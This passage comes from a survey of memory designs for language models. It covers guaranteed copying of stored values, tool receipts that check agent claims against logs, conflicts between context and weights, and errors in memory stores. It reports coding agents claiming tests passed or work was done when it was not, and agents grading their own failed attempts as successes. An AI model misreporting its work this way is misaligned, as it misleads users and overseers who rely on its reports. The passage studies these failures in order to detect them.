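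A false sentence in the prompt can also reduce a stored fact's influence, because facts and text share one set of attention weights. If the prompt says that the relief valve is for filling the boiler, any weight on those tokens leaves less for the stored fact. *SR-KI* (2025), which builds on KBLaM, combines facts and text the same way.

The most serious limitation is imprecision. The encoder compresses each value, however long, into a vector of fixed length, and the model has to reconstruct the words from that vector. Wang and colleagues say this is acceptable for descriptions but a problem for exact names and numbers. On the company emails, the answers captured the meaning of the stored text but differed in wording and detail. A person can read, check and correct the list of facts, but the model doesn't copy from it. For a boiler's pressure or a gas meter reading, an answer that is roughly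 right may be no better than a guess.

### Memories that change as the model reads

All of these memories stay fixed while the model generates text. Other designs update the memory from the incoming text, so that a model could remember a long document or an earlier conversation without keeping its tokens. The best-known is Titans, from 2025. Zhoubian and colleagues describe Titans as having a memory made of weights, which it continues to train during use, with a measure of surprise controlling what it writes. They list drift and instability among the risks of this approach, along with "objective mismatch", where the error that the update rule reduces isn't the one that matters to the user. This mismatch matters for confabulation because a surprising statement isn't necessarily true, and the update rule has no other source to compare it with.

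Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, tried six simpler designs on one small model. In most of them, the memory is a grid of numbers $P$, which changes after every turn of a conversation:

$$P_t = \gamma P_{t-1} + A_t^{\top} V_t$$

$V_t$ contains vectors for the current turn, $A_t$ determines how the update spreads them across the rows of $P$, and $\gamma$ makes older content fade. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, a turn's contribution would shrink to about a fifth of its original strength after 30 more turns. The model received only the current turn, so any information about earlier turns had to come from $P$.

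With the larger of two memory sizes, all six designs recalled something from earlier conversations. With a memory one-tenth as large, three of them failed almost completely. Jeong presents this as a low-budget pilot study with one model and one dataset, so it shows that the approach can work but not how well.

In both Titans and Jeong's designs, the memory persists outside the context window, but everything it learns in use comes from text that passed through that window. The memory may retain a user's statement "I am John Doe" for many sessions, and it may also retain a false claim in a summary that all tests passed. A person can't delete the false claim from the grid, because each update adds its numbers to rows that already contain traces of earlier turns.

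## Can a system guarantee that a stated fact came from a record?

In the designs described so far, the model generates the final answer itself, even when it has just read the right entry. Co-LMLM's software inserts stored phrases into the text, but the model then paraphrases them. KBLaM's answers only approximate the stored text. With guaranteed copying, the model instead generates the name of an entry, and ordinary software puts the entry's value into the answer.

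### How inserting a value works

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant how much warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, a patient takes. Doctors adjust this dose often, so the patient's record has an entry from March, for 5 mg a day, and a current one, for 2.5 mg. The model generates this draft:

`The patient takes {warfarin.current.dose} of warfarin a day.`

Software replaces the field in braces with the value from the record, so the nurse reads "The patient takes 2.5 mg of warfarin a day." If the model had generated the number itself, it might have dropped the decimal point and written 25 mg.

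The draft $\tilde{y}$ is a sequence of ordinary words and field names. If $d(f)$ is the value stored under field $f$, the software outputs

$$y_i = \begin{cases} d(\tilde{y}_i) & \text{if } \tilde{y}_i \text{ is a field name} \\ \tilde{y}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wherever the model names a field, the system guarantees that the reader sees exactly what the record holds under that name. Other text in the prompt can't change the value the reader sees, as it can when the model reads a retrieved passage. If a faulty summary in the context gives the dose as 5 mg, the nurse still reads 2.5 mg, provided the model named the current entry.

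But the summary could lead the model to name the March entry instead, and the nurse would then read 5 mg, copied exactly from the record. The model could also add a false inference after the right dose, such as "so the patient needs no blood test this month", or write a dose without using a field. And if a doctor typed 25 mg into the record by mistake, the software would copy 25 mg.

Developers can partly close one of these gaps with software that rejects any draft containing digits outside a field. This check wouldn't catch phrases like "half the usual dose" or "a safe amount".

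### Templates that a model writes

Programs produced text this way long before language models. People wrote templates with gaps for the figures, as Karen Kukich did for a report generator in 1983. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) says that careful templates can rule out invented values, but that they take a lot of work, suit only one subject and may sound robotic. In the paper's method, SymGen, a language model writes the template. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 receives labelled data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and writes a summary with field names in place of values. It can also write a small calculation, such as the sum of two quarters' points, for software to carry out.

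Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's to be correct. They also tried adding references afterwards, by searching the text for each value in the data. Only 35% of those references were correct for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4, presumably because many fields in a basketball table hold the same number. For reliable provenance, a system should therefore have the model name the field as it writes.

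SymGen didn't clearly make the text more accurate, though. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of famous scientists from data that sometimes contained deliberately altered facts. With SymGen, 71.8% of questions about the data could be answered correctly from the obituary, compared with 69.1% for ordinary generation. When the prompt included two examples, SymGen scored slightly lower, with 78.6% compared with 79.3% for ordinary generation.

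Showing readers where each number came from may not help them catch numbers copied from the wrong place. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to judge whether basketball summaries were correct. They made the incorrect summaries by replacing a reference to one field with a reference to another whose value was close, so the wrong number was an exact copy from the wrong field. Readers who could see each number's source decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but they were no more likely to spot the errors.

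Inserted values must also fit the grammar of the sentence. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), software adjusts them to fit, for example by turning the German surname Fehling into the genitive "Fehlings". It also records the exact position of every value it inserts.

### Checking a number instead of inserting it

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the model writes the number but must also name the record it came from. The software that displays the answer compares the number with the record and marks it "verified" if they match. A number that fails the check, or has no link to a record, gets no mark. The model can't add the mark itself by writing "verified" or a tick, because the software ignores such text.

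Developers choose how closely a stated number must match the record. The World Bank gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. If the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, a stated figure of 6% passes. Solatorio suggests requiring an exact match for drug doses.

Checking gives the model more freedom in its wording than insertion does, but the guarantee is weaker because a wrong number can still reach the reader without a mark. The check also compares only the numbers, so if the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and linked this to the Philippine record, the number would pass.

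### PEN-STACK

A system can also reject any quantity that didn't come from a tool. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes one built for genome writing, the insertion of whole genes into human DNA. Planning an insertion requires quantities that only specialised software can estimate, such as how many unintended sites an enzyme might affect.

Each of PEN-STACK's 22 tools returns a result with fixed fields for the value, its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which the tool applies. Other code can't overwrite these fields by ordinary means after the tool returns them. A result can't contain a number that no tool produced, and if a request falls outside what a tool covers, the result contains an explicit "known unknown" instead of a number.

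To see what models do without this system, Ali and colleagues asked three models for 40 plans each, with six such quantities per plan, or 240 per model. The models first had no tools and an ordinary prompt, then no tools and an instruction not to invent values, and finally access to the tools. The first three columns show the share of quantities that each model invented.

| Model | No tools | No tools, told not to invent | With tools | Resolved by a tool |
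|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Nemotron 3.5, 120 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% |

The researchers also asked 30 questions that the models had no way to answer, so they should have abstained. With the ordinary prompt, the models filled 90 to 100% of the answer slots. The researchers also collected answers under the stricter instruction but didn't score them, so the drop to 0%, 0% and 2.1% applies only to the plans.

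The high rates in the first column partly reflect the ordinary prompt, which told the models to fill in all six fields. A simple instruction then removed nearly all of the invented quantities, so prompting worked better than the paper's argument suggests. Ali and colleagues reply that zero in 240 isn't a guarantee, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%. The six quantities in a plan tend to be invented or withheld together, so it is arguably fairer to count plans. A similar calculation for zero in 40 plans gives an upper limit of about 9%.

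With the tools, none of the models invented a quantity. But "resolved" in the last column includes known unknowns, and the models returned numbers for only 54%, 59% and 20% of the quantities. The small Qwen model completed very little. The tools in this test could supply at most four of the six quantities.

The design guarantees only what enters a result. A sentence that a model then writes about that result is ordinary generated text, so the zeros in the third column are only an observation over 40 plans. Code running in the same process can also deliberately bypass the protection on results, and another program that receives a result gets ordinary data it can change.

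The experiment was also small, with 70 questions and goals, and it didn't test a leading model. PEN-STACK's developers wrote the questions, prompts and scoring rule, and nobody outside the team reviewed them.

A number can be traceable to its source and still be a poor estimate. One PEN-STACK tool predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed at a given site. Its predictions had a rank correlation with measurements of 0.57 on detailed data, where 1 would be a perfect match in order, but only about 0.16 on the kind of data the service normally uses. The source of the number is equally clear in both cases. PEN-STACK also labels the weaker predictions as unvalidated, which gives users information about reliability that the source alone wouldn't provide.

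### Finding the entry with an exact key

In the warfarin example, the main risk is that the model names the wrong entry. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, propose a store meant to make this choice exact. Each "Knowledge Object" has a subject, a predicate, an object and provenance. The subject might be the cancer drug Erlotinib, the predicate "IC50 against EGFR" (the concentration that halves the activity of a protein called EGFR), and the object 2.3 nM. The address is

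$$\text{key} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{normalise}(\text{subject}) \,\|\, \text{normalise}(\text{predicate}))$$

SHA-256 is a standard function that converts text into a fixed-length code, and even a small change in the text gives an unrelated code. A lookup therefore finds the exact entry or nothing. A small language model extracts the subject and predicate from the user's question, software fetches the entry, and a larger model writes the answer. Because a model writes the answer, Knowledge Objects don't guarantee that the stated fact is copied from the entry, but a developer could have software insert it directly.

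Similarity search can fail badly when entries are nearly identical. Zahn and Chana built 40 documents in ten groups of four, with an average similarity of 0.977 within each group. An embedding model ranked the right document first only 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random. Their remedy measures how similar the top results are to each other:

$$\rho = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

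Here $k$ is the number of results and the $e$'s are their vectors, so $\rho$ is the average similarity over all pairs. When $\rho$ exceeds 0.85, the system reorders the results by exact matches with key terms in the question. This raised the score to 100% without changing results on a standard test set.

An exact key helps only if it contains whatever distinguishes the entries. In one of the paper's examples, three trials of Erlotinib against EGFR report values of 10, 20 and 50 nM, and the documents otherwise differ only in the trial's year and phase. A key made from "Erlotinib" and "IC50 against EGFR" would be the same for all three.

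The lookup also failed 20% of the time when users phrased a question unusually, because the small model produced the wrong predicate. As with LMLM, though, software can detect a failed lookup and abstain.

Ordinary RAG and Knowledge Objects both answered every question correctly on a larger set of up to 10,000 invented drug facts, where entries were easier to tell apart. The main reason to use exact keys is therefore to handle collections with many near-duplicates, such as dose histories and test logs.

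Zahn and Chana also measured what happens to facts that exist only in the context. They had Claude compress 2,000 facts into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long, then asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 60%, so losing facts to compaction didn't cause confabulation in this test.

Lost instructions were harder to notice because the model replaced them with common defaults, such as three retries where the project had settled on seven. After three rounds of compaction, only 46% of the project's 20 special requirements survived. The exact rate of loss is uncertain because the test of facts was run only once, and in another of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recall none of the facts it was asked about after only fivefold compression. The store kept everything because compaction never touches it.

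With 7,000 facts, pasting the whole collection into the prompt cost about $0.57 per question, while Knowledge Objects cost about $0.002. The paper puts the difference at 252 times. RAG should save most of the same money, because it also avoids pasting the whole collection.

### Checking an agent's claims against a log

A model can't run a tool by itself. It generates a request, and a separate program, the runtime, carries it out. The runtime is therefore in a good position to record what an agent did. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS whose runtime writes a receipt for every tool call. The receipt lists the tool, the time, the number of results and a few key facts from the output. It also contains hashes (short codes, such as SHA-256 produces) of the input and the output. The runtime signs it with a secret key $K$ that the model never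 receives:

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{id}, \text{tool}, h_{\text{in}}, h_{\text{out}}, \text{time})$$

HMAC is a standard method for detecting changes to data, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key $K$. The model labels each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it, and software checks the claim against that receipt. The software flags the claim if an agent says it ran the tests but no receipt exists, or if the agent reports five emails but the receipt shows three.

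Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature. By the formula above, it wouldn't, because the signature covers the hash of the output but not the count or the extracted facts. To detect such a change, software would have to keep the original output and recount the results.

The test used 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 without, in four languages.

| Planted error | Caught |
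|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but each of the six types of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should match the average of the six rates, which is about 87%. The system also missed nearly 6% of the invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Real errors may well be subtler than planted ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how many false reports the system would catch in daily use.

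A genuine receipt can still be attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the exact wording of a claim, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the log of the agent's actions into one code, so that changing any of them breaks the match. In tests, the system detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions, such as moving evidence from one claim to another. When the citation and the log were separate, a checker caught only 18% of the cases in which evidence had been moved between claims.

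A valid receipt doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim, and Hu and colleagues test for that support separately. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage, so it would accept "all the tests passed" when the passage says "none of the tests passed". The rule accepted all 16 claims the researchers designed to fool it. A stricter checker still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a larger test. The system also relies on the runtime to record events accurately.

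For a claim about tests, the log must also identify the code the agent tested. In one case from *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both of its trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A runtime could store a hash of the code with each test result and compare it with the hash of the delivered file. The agent's report could then contain a field such as `{tests.final_version.result}`, which software would fill with "not run" if no hash matched, even if a summary in the context listed everything as passed.

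Such a log would still miss many false reports, because agents rarely skip testing altogether. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed in its final message to have completed more work than it had.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "All clean" after running a tool whose output ended with "No fixes applied". The output showed only that the tool had finished. They recommend reporting only what an action established, as in their example "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms."

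## Which source wins when the store, the weights and the context disagree?

Without guaranteed copying, the right entry can be in the prompt and still not determine the answer. In some cases, it shouldn't.

If a store contains the name of a company's new chief executive and the model's weights still hold the old one, the store should win. But a chat assistant's store might contain a user's remark that, according to their school, the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye. This example comes from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether assistants rely too much on what users said earlier. The store records the remark accurately, but the weights should win on whether the wall is visible.

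The store can also disagree with what the user writes now. The nurse asking about warfarin might mention that the patient takes 5 mg a day, but the record has 2.5 mg. The record is right if she is thinking of the dose from March, but she is right if a doctor changed the dose ten minutes ago and nobody has updated the record. The assistant can't tell from the two numbers which is correct, so it should ask.

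When two entries conflict, the newer one should usually win if the question is about the present, and the older one if the question is about the period it describes. A new entry can also invalidate an old one without mentioning it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The assistant shouldn't then suggest cycling when it plans next week's commute.

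### When models follow a false context

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how easily a false sentence overrides what a model learned in training. He used 450 questions from PopQA, a third about well-known subjects and a third about obscure ones. In one version, a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, came just before the question. In another, the model had already answered in an earlier turn, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed and supplied the same sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 questions, in which the models were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

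| Model | False sentence only, well-known subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

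The results in the first column are less alarming than they look because the prompt is ambiguous. Someone who supplies a sentence and then asks about it may want the answer that the sentence gives. When told to use only the document, all five models correctly gave its false answer every time. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini seem to follow the text by default, but one instruction can reverse this. The two open models were much worse at following that instruction.

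Models resisted more when they had already answered, though some of the difference may be because that version of the prompt also mentioned a disagreement. Llama resisted partly because some of the false answers were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Its resistance also depended on its knowledge. When the prompt included its earlier answer, Llama switched on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

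### What predicts whether a model resists

In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models retained memorised facts about popular subjects more than facts about obscure ones. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked this pattern on 31 open models, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models generally kept the memorised answer more often. The frequency of a country's name predicted resistance to the prompt's claim in 17 of the models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Post-training made Qwen3 models an average of 13 points less likely to keep the memorised answer, but made one version of Ministral 21 points more likely to keep it.

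The wording of the question mattered more than any of these. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question as a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of..." shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 points. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. But in all 31 models, a fluent passage elaborating the false claim made the false answer more likely, by a median of 19 points. A compaction summary is also fluent and detailed, so a false sentence in one may be especially persuasive.

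Facts that change often may be the hardest to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to the context better than its popularity did. This would be unfortunate, because changeable facts are the main reason to keep a store. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but his questions were mostly about films and books, and he measured change by how often people edited the subject's page in the database Wikidata.

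A model's disbelief in its input seems to matter less when the task is plainly to report what the data contains. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote text from true and false data, and the false data lowered the quality ratings by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. However, the effect was three to four times larger when a different model was the judge.

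### When two texts disagree

In the coding agent's case, the log entry and the false summary are both in the context, so the conflict is mainly within the context rather than with the weights. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven models tested on contradictions within the context favoured earlier evidence. If software lists entries from oldest to newest, a model with this bias would favour the outdated entry.

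Models also respond to where a statement comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products that differed in one value. The models tended to prefer government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. The same could happen when a false "all tests passed" appears in the summary, a progress note and the agent's last message, while the log has only one line about it.

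Schuster and colleagues also gave the models the option "Can't be answered". The prompt gave no way to tell which value was right, but most models still tended to pick one. When no sources were named, the probability they gave to "Can't be answered" ranged from 0.2% to 59%. These models are older than those in Jeripity Venkata's tests, and newer ones may abstain more.

Memory systems for chat assistants have the same difficulty. Xiang and colleagues found that putting a user's mistaken belief before a factual question cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56% to 40%. They also tested whether systems use a user's current preference after it changes. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the memory system Mem0 was right 53% of the time when it retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both versions. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison is rough. When given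 the whole conversation, the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 78% of these questions and Qwen3-8B on 28%.

Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate improved its results by about 32 points when a memory conflicted with evidence and the model had the whole conversation. The same instruction made it 13 to 21 points worse at using memories it should have used. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points.

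Chao and colleagues' conflicts are harder because no sentence contradicts another. They wrote 400 cases like the broken leg and asked three questions about each. One asked directly whether the old information still held, one assumed it did, and one made a request whose answer depended on the change. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best score was 55.2%. Systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it, and often accepted outdated assumptions in requests.

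### How TASK Memory works

In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) study the errors models make when the store is right and the note is already in the prompt. They tested five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and identified three kinds.

- The model ignores the note and gives the outdated answer from its weights. This happened in 5 to 46% of cases, counting only questions where the model gives the outdated answer without the note. The highest figure is for Llama-3.1-8B, and those errors amount to about 18% of all the questions in that test.
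- The model applies the note to something else. If a note gives one musician's instrument, the model may name that instrument when asked about another musician. On CounterFact, a set of invented changes to facts, this happened in 5 to 24% of cases, counting only questions the model answers correctly without the note.
- The model gives an outdated value when the store contains both versions. This happened in 53% of answers about revised facts for Qwen3-8B, but only 14% for Llama-3.1-8B.

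A remedy that simply pushes the model towards its context would reduce the first error and increase the second. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, describe such a push. They averaged a model's activations for questions asked alone, did the same for those questions after a contradicting passage, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector $v$ that they add to the activations $h$ at one layer:

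$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding the vector, which is called steering, moves the model towards its trained answers when $\alpha$ is positive and towards the context when $\alpha$ is negative. In one test, steering towards the context raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that followed the context from 37% to 56%.

TASK Memory steers the model separately for each entry and each question. An entry has three parts: a text note that states the fact, a small removable edit to one layer's weights that also encodes it, and two steering vectors, $v^+$ for adopting the note and $v^-$ for disregarding it. Zhao and Wu use the edit's key to test whether a question is about the entry.

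To make the key for a note about a person, software runs the model on several sentences about them and averages the vectors that an early layer computes at the last token of the name. It then reduces the influence of patterns common in ordinary text and rescales the result $\hat{u}$ so that a perfect match scores 1. For a new question $x$, the match is the best score at any token:

$$r(x) = \max_t \; \hat{u} \cdot k_t(x)$$

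Here $k_t(x)$ is the vector that the same layer computes at token $t$. The gate $g$ is 1 if $r(x)$ reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold lies halfway between the lowest score on texts about the subject and the highest score on similar texts about other subjects. If those were 0.8 and 0.4, it would be 0.6. The software then changes the activations at a later layer:

$$h' = h + g\,v^+ + (1-g)\,v^-$$

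Training adjusts $v^+$ to make the note's answer more likely on questions about the subject. It adjusts $v^-$ so that the model answers other questions as if the note weren't there. In the full system, an ordinary word-matching search selects two candidate notes. The gate also determines whether the model sees each note and whether that note's weight edit is active.

### What TASK Memory achieved

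The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact. The note was in the prompt for every question, including those about other subjects.

| What the system used | Gave the note's answer to reworded questions about its subject | Gave the note's answer to questions about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Note only | 88.2% | 39.2% |
| Note and one steering vector without a gate | 88.2% | 43.5% |
| Note and weight edit | 96.8% | 52.7% |
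| Note and gated steering pair | 96.7% | 7.5% |

In all five models and on both sets of questions, the gated pair cut the rate of reverting to the outdated answer to 1.5% or less. Without the note, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer only 1.7% of the time, as often as the unmodified model, so the vectors don't hold the facts.

Zhao and Wu used one score for both using notes correctly and leaving other answers intact. With 300 entries in the store, ordinary search scored 0.782 and the full system scored 0.946. The simplest part of the system, hiding the notes that failed the gate, raised the score to 0.898 on its own and so achieved about 70% of the improvement. With 3,000 entries, gated notes and steering still scored 0.926, while ordinary search fell to 0.731. The weight edit added nothing on single facts, but it raised accuracy from 69% to 77% on questions that combine several facts.

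The main remedy for revised facts is to retire the old entry. When new information arrives, the model judges whether it updates an existing entry, and if so, software removes the old note, edit and vectors together. Retiring old entries cut outdated answers from 55% to 10% on Qwen3-8B and from 48% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B in the version with notes and steering. Steering wasn't essential, since ordinary search with old versions retired reduced outdated answers from 51% to 0.7% on development data. If both versions stayed in the store, steering made Llama much worse, because each version's vector pushed the model towards its own answer.

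Zhao and Wu registered their main comparisons in advance and ran each test set once, which makes the results more credible than those of many preprints. But TASK Memory needs access to a model's internals, and writing one entry takes about 29 seconds on one GPU. The judge missed 14% of real updates on Qwen3-8B. In stores with several facts about each subject, Llama's judge wrongly retired 34% of entries. The system answered 34% of questions about long conversations correctly. When the model read the whole conversation, it answered 60% correctly but took in 65 times as much text. With Gemma-3-27B, the largest model tested, TASK Memory was no better than plain notes on one of the two question sets.

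These tests also differ in what they count as an error. The changes in CounterFact are invented, so the "outdated" answer is generally the true one. A model that keeps that answer is ignoring a correct memory by Zhao and Wu's definition, but resisting a false document by Jeripity Venkata's. The only difference is whether the researchers have stipulated that the text is correct. Steering a model to follow its notes will therefore make it follow false notes too, as Zhao and Wu acknowledge. They recommend checking sources before anything enters the store.

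### Ways of deciding between sources

Suppose again that the log contains "tests: not run" and the summary contains "they all passed". Developers have at least four ways to decide between them.

A learned gate inside the network is one way to settle the conflict. Engram's gate tends to close when an entry contradicts the context. TASK Memory's gate has an advantage here because it responds to what the question is about, so it should open for the log entry whatever the summary contains. It is less clear whether the log would then prevail, since Zhao and Wu designed the steering for conflicts between a note and the weights. Vectors trained for a different entry gave about 60% of the benefit, so the steering may work partly by making the model follow any relevant text it has, including the summary. Lou and colleagues' ungated vector has this weakness more clearly, because it favours everything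 in the prompt over the weights.

Developers can instead train the model to prefer some sources. Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. A false statement would then gain less from appearing three times. But the model can identify a source only by its label, which is also text, so it may mistake a summary containing the words "according to the test log" for the log itself. Instructing the model to rely on the log might work without any training. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that such instructions have a strong effect, though he tested one document against the weights, not two conflicting texts.

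A fixed priority rule outside the model is stricter. Software could treat the newest log entry for the current code as the only source for test results, and either insert its value or withhold the answer. The false summary then couldn't change the value, although it could still mislead the model about which field to name. The rule can also be wrong, for example if the hospital's record always outranks a nurse reporting a change made ten minutes ago. And it works only where software can tell that two entries concern the same thing. Software can match two warfarin doses for one patient by their shared key, but no such key connects a broken leg to the cycling habit it may interrupt. Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMEM, looks for such consequences when it saves new information, but it has to infer them, so its mistakes can enter the store.

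The remaining option is to show the user the conflict, for example that the session summary lists the tests as passed but the log has no test run for this version of the code. The user still sees the false statement, but next to the evidence against it. Software would have to detect the disagreement, because models by default usually follow one source. Yang, Liu and colleagues found internal signs of such conflicts in models even when the models' answers don't resolve them, and a developer might be able to use those signs to trigger a warning. If warnings were frequent, people would learn to ignore them.

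For test results, the fixed rule is the best of the four, because nothing the agent or user writes can change whether a test ran. A patient's dose can change before anyone updates the record, so the software should insert the recorded dose only when nobody has reported a later change. Otherwise, it should show both doses with their dates.

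## Who writes the store, and what happens when an entry is wrong?

If software always inserts the recorded value, a mistake in the record reaches every answer that uses that value. A confabulation normally leaves a model's context when the conversation ends, but one saved by a memory system can come back in any later conversation, and nothing in its wording shows that a model made it up.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested the effect of a single bad entry by changing that entry while keeping its position and the surrounding context the same. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a memory that the question required raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. A missing memory therefore looks slightly worse than a distorted one, but a model that finds nothing can still abstain.

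### Four kinds of writer

An entry can come from a curated source, an automatic log, a user or the model.

Curated sources, such as boiler manuals, and automatic logs, such as test records, may contain errors, but those errors don't come from the model or the conversation. A chat transcript is also a log, but it is ground truth only for who said what. If a model falsely claimed that the tests passed, the transcript would be accurate only as a record that the model made that claim.

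Users are usually the best source on their own preferences and plans, but a model often interprets what they say in conversation before it reaches the store. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a user says that a new fascination with parrots made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system saves "Dislikes parrots".

The least independent writer is a model that summarises its own conversations or work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that save and grade their past attempts at tasks, then reuse some of them. When no ground truth is available, the grade typically comes from the agent itself or a closely related model. An agent that grades a failed attempt as a success can therefore save it as a good example.

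*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2026) reports that errors in saved experience compound and make later work worse. It also shows that results on later tasks can be used to judge an entry's quality without separate labeling. If tasks that reuse an entry keep going badly, the entry is probably bad. But this works only if the system can tell that a task went badly, which again requires something outside the model, such as a failed test.

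Memory systems also merge and reword old entries, which can introduce errors into correct ones. *Memory Is a Derivation* tracked memories through repeated rewriting and found that the recorded dates of events shifted, as did whether events were recorded as planned, uncertain or completed. The rounds of rewriting also differed in other ways, so the rewriting may not be the only cause.

A model can also drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. The web page *Useful memories become faulty* describes an agent that worked through 15 science tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment. The agent scored 203 points higher when it drew lessons only from the current task than when it merged them with lessons from all earlier tasks. One merged entry recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, although many of those tasks require cooling. The accompanying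 paper, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, 2026), concludes that models need to merge memories "without overwriting the evidence they depend on".

Keeping the original text also helps with answering questions. *MemDerive* (2026) tested systems on facts they had to work out from recorded events. Four memory systems answered 30 to 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for BM25, the word-matching search, on the raw history.

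### What HaluMem found

Most tests of memory score only the final answer, so they can't show whether a wrong answer came from failing to save a fact, update it or use it. HaluMem checks each step. Chen and colleagues invented 20 users whose jobs, relationships and tastes change over 10 to 20 years, and generated about 30,000 rounds of dialogue from their life stories. The benchmark has 3,467 questions and a list of 14,948 facts and changes that a system should save. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the material in them correct.

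The dialogues also contain traps, in which the assistant says something false about the user and the user doesn't respond to it. If a system saves the remark, it records the assistant's error as a lasting fact about the user.

The evaluation covered six systems, including two versions of Mem0. GPT-4o answered each question from the 20 most relevant memories and also did the scoring. Zep has no function for listing what it saved from a conversation, so its first two results are missing.

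| System | Facts saved | Traps saved | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3% | 44.3% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
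| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

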